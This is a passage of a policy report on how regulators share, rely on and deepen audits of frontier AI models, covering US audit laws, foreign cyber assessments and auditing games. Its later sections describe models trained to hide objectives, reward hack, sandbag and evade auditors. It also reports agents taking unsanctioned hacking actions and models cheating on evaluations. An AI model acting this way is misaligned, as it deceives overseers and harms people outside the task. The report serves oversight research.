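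A cheaper option is for a regulator to influence what other people's investigators ask. OpenAI added a question to METR's list, and a regulator could ask to add one too, such as whether the agents had attacked any systems in its country. It could also ask for the private version of the report and promise to keep it confidential. The EU's AI Office could probably demand that version from the developer, but a regulator without that power would need the developer's consent.

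## The view that regulators should share auditors

A regulator already shares an auditor when it asks to read another investigator's private report. The argument for doing this deliberately is mainly economic. There are few developers to audit and few people who can audit them, so one well-equipped team could examine each developer and many authorities could use its findings. The team could be a private firm under public supervision, an agency that serves several countries, or an institute that they own together.

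### One audit with many readers

Auditors have to negotiate access, learn how a company keeps its records, build tests and interview staff, however many governments want the results. If ten regulators each audited five developers at the same time, and each audit took ten specialists, they would need 500 specialists, about five times the technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute. One shared audit of each developer would bring that down to 50, plus perhaps two people at each regulator to read the reports, for a total of 70.

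Developers gain too, because their engineers have to explain each system only once. Each extra team with deep access is another possible source of leaks. If each of ten teams independently had a 1% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one such leak would be nearly 10%.

When regulators share one auditor, they lose the chance for one audit to catch what another missed. In the hypothetical example from the first section, the weak audit passed 60% of unsafe models and the strong one passed 10%. Suppose five regulators each run the weak audit and a model has to pass all five. If their mistakes were independent, only about 8% of unsafe models would get through, slightly fewer than with one strong audit. About 23% of safe models would also fail at least once, if each audit wrongly failed 5% of them. But five regulators with ordinary accounts would probably use similar public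 tests and miss the same faults, so the share of unsafe models that get through could be close to 60%.

The case for one deep audit is therefore good if the alternative is several similar shallow ones, but weaker if it is two deep audits by teams with different methods, which together could let through as few as 1% of unsafe models. With a single auditor, any mistake in the report affects every regulator that uses it.

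### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At Level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now a regulator that uses a private audit is still partly trusting the developer.

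They ask for more access at higher levels, and this can include a model's internals and training process, company records and staff. A company could show its most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises, or have an AI system summarise it. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests caution about AI summaries.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. This would be particularly useful to regulators without model access, who might otherwise keep citing a report after the developer had changed the model.

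To keep auditors independent, the group recommends that they disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies can't pick an auditor for being lenient. People who move between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before doing related work. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, would set standards, with government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A regulator with two or three specialists could not repeat a deep audit, but it could check whether the auditor was in good standing and which level the audit had reached.

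Private auditors may also adapt faster than legislation. Daniel King of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation makes this argument in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, where he praises Congress's main bill on the subject for licensing private verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Models have quickly outgrown the British institute's hacking tests, which supports his argument.

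### The case for public bodies

An earlier study, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion about the most sensitive work. It compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft certification, medical software approval, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants.

The study divides an audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. It then identifies who does each step in each industry. For aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

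To explain the difference, Stein and colleagues scored each industry on how badly it could harm outsiders, how uncertain its risks were, how costly its claims were to check and how sensitive the information was. They used rough proxies, such as a national risk register for the severity of harm and the share of technical standards still in development for uncertainty. They also measured how much a few firms dominated the market. Public bodies tended to be more involved in industries where these scores were high.

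Frontier AI scores high on most of them, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security, under public oversight.

The study describes what governments have chosen in the nine regimes, but doesn't measure whether any of them worked well. It assumes that oversight is effective when the type of auditor suits the industry. Public inspectors may dominate aviation for historical reasons, or because voters expect them after crashes. The recommendation is plausible, but nine cases are weak evidence.

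The study estimates that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. It describes its estimates as initial and rough, and notes that an industry's size is an imperfect guide to how many audits it needs. Even the low end of that estimate would be several times the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit.

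The advice suits small regulators poorly. Stein and colleagues think private firms may be more efficient at reading governance records and running black-box tests, but these are the jobs small regulators could most easily do themselves. They want public bodies to do the white-box work, which small regulators can't afford. A small country could follow the advice only by sharing a public body with other countries.

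Brundage and colleagues would let private auditors do the white-box work as well. Robert Trager is an author of both papers, though the later one says that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. A government can also combine the approaches by appointing private experts itself, as the European Commission can. The government then chooses the auditor and sets the questions but doesn't have to employ every specialist permanently.

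### Agencies that several countries share

The EU AI Office already serves 27 countries. They share its decisions as well as its inspectors, since the Commission can restrict a model across the whole EU market. An authority in Malta doesn't have to obtain an audit report, understand it and decide what to do. But it can't use the Commission's powers to investigate a frontier developer itself, so it must persuade the Commission to act on any local concern.

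Countries without a common lawmaker could own an institute jointly and still make their own decisions. If four countries could each afford five specialists, each could send one team the size of METR's to one company, but by pooling their staff they could field six such teams, or keep some people at home to write tests in their own languages. AI safety institutes have already run joint tests, but a jointly owned institute would also have a common staff and budget.

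Regional organisations such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations or the African Union could host an institute like this. Unlike the EU, neither can pass laws that bind companies directly, so each member would have to name the institute as its inspector in national law, or the institute would have to negotiate access by contract. The members would also have to agree on who chooses the questions, who may read the answers, and what happens if one of them leaks a developer's secrets.

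A larger combined market might persuade a developer to cooperate, but market size alone may not be enough. Even the EU waited months for access to Mythos. Another US ban on foreign nationals, like the one in June 2026, would also stop a regional institute's staff from testing an American model, even on the developer's premises in San Francisco. The institute would therefore need an understanding with the US government as well as with the developer.

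### Who chooses, pays and reads in the United States

Most leading developers are American, so other countries are most likely to want to share audits commissioned under American rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers.

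The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment may not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have relevant expertise, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

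The auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to public agencies.

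A compliance audit mostly checks whether a company keeps its promises. Audits under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would also assess whether those promises are good enough. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill, and its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It went to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and was still before Congress in September.

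The bill would require two kinds of audit. A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million in that period, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A company above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This organization would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only inside the company. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

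In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner piece about an earlier draft of the bill, Fathom compares this model of verification to crash-testing a product. Fathom is a non-profit that says it helped develop the model. The bill itself requires the verifier to have a plan with benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary must approve, but it doesn't list tests that every AI model has to undergo. A verifier could satisfy it with rigorous testing or with a careful reading of documents, depending on what the Under Secretary accepts.

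According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supports the audit requirement, the first federal mandate for outside assessment it has backed. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but objects that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Without such records, an auditor may have to reconstruct the reasons for a release from what staff remember months later.

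If it passed, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in this area. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin.

The White House has a faster but voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law, as Rugaber, Weissert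 and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Four weeks is little time to select an auditor and negotiate deep access, though OpenAI may have a head start because it signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. The board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

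| Audit | Status | Main question | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Does the developer comply with the act? | Developer | Developer, but not by result | Developer; state emergency agency and attorney general; public gets a summary and redacted version |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Developer | Developer, but not by result | Developer; federal officials; states that opt in and the public get redacted versions |
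| FRONTIER Act, verification | Bill | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? | Developer, from a licensed pool | Presumably the developer | Developer and Under Secretary; US Attorney General on request; public gets a redacted version |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Do the company's controls work? | Company | Presumably the company | Committee of the company's board |

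State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports under the FRONTIER Act. Up to 50 states could then share one audit instead of each sending its own team. Each attorney general would get at least a redacted copy and could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad.

### Independence and the shortage of auditors

In all four cases the developer chooses its auditor. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove the auditor's interest in being hired again. An auditor with three clients that pay equal fees loses a third of its income if one leaves. A regulator could weaken this pressure by collecting a fee from developers and appointing the auditor itself. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees for outside auditors and public testing bodies. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less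 dependent on the companies they audit.

The FRONTIER Act relies on licences instead. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This would give verifiers a strong reason to find faults, though they might also list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. They would face little pressure from lawsuits, because the bill makes them immune from almost all suits over a catastrophe, except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This immunity might persuade more firms to enter the market, but victims of a careless audit would have little recourse.

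Personal ties are harder to regulate. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replies that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier developers, although it did accept free use of OpenAI's models for that work. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR.

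These facts don't show that the investigation was biased. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to testing models. A long waiting period between jobs would make auditors more independent, but there would be fewer of them, at least at first.

Larger consultancies could add staff. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, though that isn't the same as auditing a frontier developer from inside. Auditors could divide the work. Stein and colleagues advise each auditor to specialise in one or two subjects, and the FRONTIER Act lets a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment as long as it remains responsible for the whole.

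The bill makes some allowance for a shortage of auditors. Its verification duty would start no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation able to take on a client, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, would report each year on the number and independence of licensed organisations. California has also created a registry of AI auditors and will ban unregistered ones from working, while Virginia is studying a licensing system, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A foreign regulator could consult such a registry for free, but registration wouldn't show whether an auditor's last audit was any good.

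### Whether a foreign regulator may read the findings

Anyone in any country may read the public versions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would describe in its report the materials it reviewed, its methods and any limits on its access. The public version would have to explain what kind of material the company had removed and why. A regulator in Nairobi could therefore learn, for example, that the verifier never saw a model's activations, and treat a favourable conclusion with more caution.

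The company could remove details that would reveal trade secrets, weaken cybersecurity or expose its methods of preventing harm. Other regulators often need those details, because they show how a filter works and how testers got past it. The bill's audit provisions don't give any foreign authority the full report, and they exempt verification reports held by the Under Secretary from the American freedom-of-information law. State attorneys general could challenge a redaction, but foreign regulators could not. Under the White House accord, a foreign regulator might get nothing, because the auditors report to the company's board.

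Even the full report might not answer a foreign government's question. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A country that gets few of the benefits but shares the risk of a cyberattack could reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Brundage and colleagues would let some regulators see full audit reports, and the developer's contract with its auditor could name those regulators in advance. A country could also require the full report before the model can be sold there. The developer would already have paid for the audit, so the regulator would need only a secure way to receive the report and someone able to understand it. A large market like the EU could probably insist on this, but a developer might leave a small market rather than comply, so small countries have a reason to make the demand together.

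## The view that smaller countries can rely on foreign assessments

A country too small to demand a developer's audit report can still use tests that another government has run. A model's weights are the same in Nairobi as in London, so if British testers have shown that a model can write working attack software, Kenyan testers would learn little by repeating the work. Supporters of reliance think the Kenyan regulator should use the British result in its own decision and remain responsible for that decision. They think it should spend its effort on questions British testers are unlikely to study, such as how the model behaves in Kiswahili.

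*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of AI policy and finds strong benefits from handling model evaluations internationally, partly because governments differ so much in capacity. Developers also have reasons to prefer this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that they will resist tailoring access for each institute or waiting through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. It suggests that institutes could specialise, for example in interpretability or biology.

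Dangerous tests are also safer when fewer organisations run them. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, AI agents in one of the institute's routine hacking tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute has a large technical staff, but in October 2026 it was still improving the security of its test systems. A regulator with three specialists therefore has good reason to leave such tests to someone else.

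### Degrees of reliance

Regulators can rely on foreign work to different degrees, and each degree requires something of them.

| Degree of reliance | What the regulator gets | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a published report | Selected results, often after the model's release | Someone who understands what the tests measured and on which version |
| Receiving the full report in confidence | Details of failures and methods, perhaps transcripts | Secure storage, a legal basis for secrecy and, usually, the developer's consent |
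| Joint work | A say in the questions and first-hand experience | Its own testers or language experts, time and some computing |
| Formal recognition | A foreign conclusion that counts in its own procedures | Rules on which assessors and versions qualify, and when a result expires |

Anyone can read a published report, but confidential reports are harder to share, partly because the institutes have different jobs. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk et al., 2025) points out that the British institute handles companies' proprietary information, while the EU AI Office is a regulator. A developer that cooperates voluntarily with the British institute might stop if its disclosures could lead to an EU fine. To receive a report, the regulator might have to promise not to use it for enforcement, which would remove much of its value.

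Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share information on frontier capabilities and research findings, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Australian institute was still being set up, so for now it will probably receive more information than it shares. Britain and the United States had gone further in 2024, when they agreed to test models together and share access to them (UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). Later that year, they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

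None of these agreements, as the governments describe them, commits one country to accept another's conclusions, the way some medicines regulators accept those of foreign regulators. It is also unclear what conclusions a country would accept, because the American and British institutes publish measurements of what a model can do, usually without declaring it safe or unsafe. Each government still has to decide how much risk to accept.

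Even a good foreign assessment may reach an institution that can't act on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts eleven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or an equivalent, and finds that governments tend to keep evaluation separate from enforcement. A country that wants to rely on foreign tests therefore needs a way to pass the findings from its institute to its regulator.

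### What the Kimi K3 assessment can support

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of the information available to a foreign regulator. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. It covers only hacking, which they tested in two ways.

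ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

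The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

A regulator anywhere can conclude from this that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own, if someone directs it and gives it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. These findings are enough to justify warning local businesses. The regulator can't conclude much about a well-defended bank, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a path for the attacker.

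The regulator also can't tell how reliably K3 succeeds, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It is also unclear whether the institutes tested exactly what people later downloaded, because they ran their tests before the planned release of the weights. They write that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited which tests they ran. They updated the page on 12 August, but they still describe the release as planned and don't report repeating the tests on the published weights.

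For the comparison with American models, the institutes switched off those models' system-level safeguards. The results therefore rank what the models can do, not how much help a criminal could get from the public versions. A weaker model that never refuses could be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one with effective safeguards. The written findings also don't name the "most cyber-capable U.S. models", which makes the comparison harder to check.

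The institutes also give K3 an overall hacking score, using a method adapted from school examinations. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the basic version. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time. K3's score comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more kinds of hacking. If K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers, its overall score will be wrong.

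Some differences between reports come from the testing itself. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, two weeks before the joint assessment gave it 24%. The joint assessment doesn't explain the change. K3's lead of eight points is probably real, but a foreign regulator shouldn't put much weight on a lead of two or three. UK AISI had announced that week that it found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and the K3 assessment doesn't mention whether anyone checked for it.

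Finally, the assessment doesn't cover biology, chemical weapons, fine-tuned versions or other languages. CAISI's broader GLM-5.2 report found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but resisted attempts to hijack it better than other open-weight models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check its setup. It didn't test Z.ai's own service and warns that results there may differ, especially for safeguards. A country whose citizens mostly use that service would have to test it separately.

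A headline figure can mislead even when the measurements behind it are good. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier, while UK AISI found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. CAISI's figure covers several subjects, while UK AISI's covers only hacking. A regulator preparing for cyberattacks should use UK AISI's figure, because with CAISI's it could overestimate how much time it has.

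### Joint tests by the international network

Small countries can take part in testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

In November 2024, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot test on one model. According to the Network, they documented their methods, which let them discuss how differences between them affected the results. They also ran the tests on two software platforms to start a discussion of how to make such tools work together better. The next exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international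 testing of foundation AI models* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a third, published in July 2025, which tested AI agents. The United States was not among its listed participants.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two more models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people from the participating countries checked the judgements in their own languages. France and Kenya also wrote new tasks.

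The agents passed about 40% of the English tests. They were slightly safer in English overall, but in some categories there was no clear difference and in others they did worse in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, pass rates had reached about 99%. The tasks and models were different, so the lower pass rates don't measure how much riskier agents are, but they are a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's safety score when a company wants to use the model as an agent.

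One judge disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages they were too lenient. An automatic score from abroad could therefore miss problems that a local speaker would notice. A regulator could check this fairly cheaply. It would need about 130 independent tasks in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 40% and 57% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 40% and 45% would take about 1,500.

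The UK led the part on hacking, in which testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-source models on two sets of tasks. The teams began with the same settings, and then each varied some of them. One model did worse when the testers made its outputs more random, while the other barely changed. Technical faults in the test machines appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low. Doubling the limit on how much text the agents could process produced almost no extra successes, though UK AISI found in 2026 that higher computing limits change agents' measured abilities.

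The participants hid the models' names and mainly studied how to test agents. A regulator therefore can't use the results to approve or reject a product, but its staff can learn how to run a test and spot a bad one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers further guidance on choosing and running tests. It leaves out safeguard tests, propensities and the interpretation of results, which a regulator relying on other people's tests needs most.

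### Objections to relying on other governments

An assessor may put its own country's interests first. CAISI's official duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's page under the center's new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates", according to NIST. The model assessments CAISI has published since then appear to be mostly or entirely of Chinese models.

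Foreign assessors' measurements can still be sound. CAISI reported strengths as well as weaknesses in GLM-5.2, and anyone with the skills can repeat its public tests. Comparing different assessors' results also helps. But a regulator can't correct for reports that were never published. For example, the public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic. UK AISI fills part of this gap by publishing tests of American models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

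Governments may also keep their most serious findings secret. The American centre leads unclassified evaluations and works with the intelligence agencies on classified ones. A November report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a classified annex. The report warns that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. An ally might get the secret findings through intelligence channels, but many countries would not. Those countries could at least ask the assessor whether anything it has withheld contradicts its published conclusion, and treat a refusal to answer as a reason for caution.

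Foreign testers may also overlook what matters locally. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Someone who tested it only in English would have missed the censorship in Chinese. Those who favor relying on foreign assessments can accept this point, since they want small regulators to spend their time on local languages and uses.

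Changes to a model are a bigger problem, because a foreign assessment may not cover the version that local people use. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't reflect public use. The institute also couldn't properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards before launch, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A regulator can use the capability results but should test the safeguards itself, which it can do from an ordinary account.

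Anyone can make a new version of an open-weight model. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. If a local bank says it uses the original model, the regulator can compare the fingerprint of the bank's file with that of the published one. If the bank has fine-tuned the model, the foreign assessment is only a starting point.

A political decision can also end access overnight, as the US order against Anthropic did in June 2026. Published reports would remain available, but foreign testers couldn't check them or examine the next version. Adding a British assessor might not help, because its testers are foreign nationals too. Agreements with several institutes protect better against one of them losing its budget or deciding to stop sharing than against an order like this.

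Some developers may have no foreign assessor. The British and American governments give the leading Chinese open-weight models some attention, but often after release and only on selected risks. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, for example, is dated about three weeks after the model came out. A less popular model, or one that a local company has adapted, may never be tested abroad.

### Open-weight models as an exception

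Open-weight models are the easiest for a small regulator to examine on its own. Anyone can download the weights, so the regulator has white-box access without asking the developer. It can also keep its test questions secret by running the tests on its own machines, and nobody can withdraw its copy after a political dispute.

Some of these models count as frontier models under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which includes models up to a year behind the best. A regulator with no legal powers over developers can therefore examine the internals of some frontier models if it can rent enough computing power and has someone who knows what to look for. It also needs to isolate any hacking tests from the internet.

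A smaller country's regulator could begin by testing GLM-5.2 without its refusal training. CAISI warns that users can remove this training, but it did not test a version without it. The regulator could remove the training itself, or hire an expert to do it, and then measure what the model will do and how well it does it. This would tell the regulator more about misuse than testing the model's refusals, because a criminal with a copy of the model can remove the training too.

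The weights come without the developer's test records and usually without its training data, so the regulator still couldn't check most claims about the company's conduct. It also couldn't recall copies already downloaded, but it could warn the public or keep the model out of hospitals and government offices.

A regulator's findings about open models would not apply directly to closed ones, although its staff could practise on open models before asking a developer for deeper access. Foreign tests of closed models can help a small country anticipate what open models will be able to do. If the gap that UK AISI measured in hacking ability persists, a dangerous new skill in a closed model will probably appear 4 to 7 months later in a downloadable one, whose users can remove any safeguards. A small country that reads the British report when it comes out has about that long to prepare.

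## What looking inside a model finds that outside testing misses

A regulator can download an open-weight model and examine its internals, but for a closed model it needs the developer's consent or a legal power. Whether this access is worth pursuing depends on how much more an auditor learns with it. Researchers have tried to measure this by planting a fault in a model, giving auditors different tools, and counting how often the auditors find it. In these experiments, examining internals worked better for some audit questions and outside testing worked better for others.

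### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known game. Researchers trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means earning high marks from the process that grades it without doing what the graders wanted. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API failed.

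The result supports deep access, but it doesn't show which part of the access mattered. The team that failed lacked the training data as well as the weights, and an auditor can read training data without interpretability tools. A single failure could also be due to bad luck or a lack of skill.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). Three or four auditors received five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have, and three were harmless. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on activations. They judged only one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and recommended releasing one that sandbagged.

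The activations contained evidence that could have prevented this mistake. The auditors' probes gave high deception scores to the sandbagging model they cleared. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits that the opposing team had trained into other models, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors couldn't separate the two signals, so they relied on the transcripts instead. They were 95% confident that one harmless model was sandbagging, although it was a copy of their small trusted reference model, padded to look larger.

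In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the hidden performance of the sandbagging model they had missed. They also stopped suspecting one of the harmless models. But they abandoned their correct verdict on the other sandbagging model because they had no time to train it on the one task where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would have raised the model's score on that task by about 35 percentage points. The auditors finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

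Fine-tuning also improved some harmless models, in one case by 10 points, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. In an earlier trial with cruder sandbagging, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models from outputs alone without accusing any harmless ones. The two games covered only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such audits succeed. Still, fine-tuning helped the auditors more than activations did.

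### What better questions can find

Games with human auditors are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. One correct guess was enough for success, a more generous standard than a real audit could use.

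The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. The most effective tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and present them in unusual ways. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the audited model continued raw text without the usual chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when it was given the opening words of its reply.

None of the five tools that used the models' internals did as well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. The worst tool, which tried to steer models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3% because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and sent the agent after false leads.

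Access to internals did help with some models. Using ordinary chat, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the bias in eight, because the tool showed features related to AI governance and the agent then asked about the subject. However, it found the bias in 15 runs when it supplied the opening words of the model's replies. No internal tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but having the models write the user's messages revealed it, because they invented users from Anthropic.

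The best tools in AuditBench count as black-box, but they rely on removing the chat format or writing the start of a reply, which a developer may not allow from an ordinary account. A regulator without those controls would probably get results closer to the 35.5%. It could ask the developer for control over the raw input, which would reveal much less than sharing the weights.

Better auditors might also learn more from a model's internals. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer models outperform, and it sometimes ignored good evidence. For example, when it audited a model that cheated on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

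Other experiments with planted secrets have also had mixed results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that both black-box and white-box techniques could help auditors. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a fixed set of black-box techniques never detected a model's planted loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom the model was loyal to.

### When a model explains itself falsely

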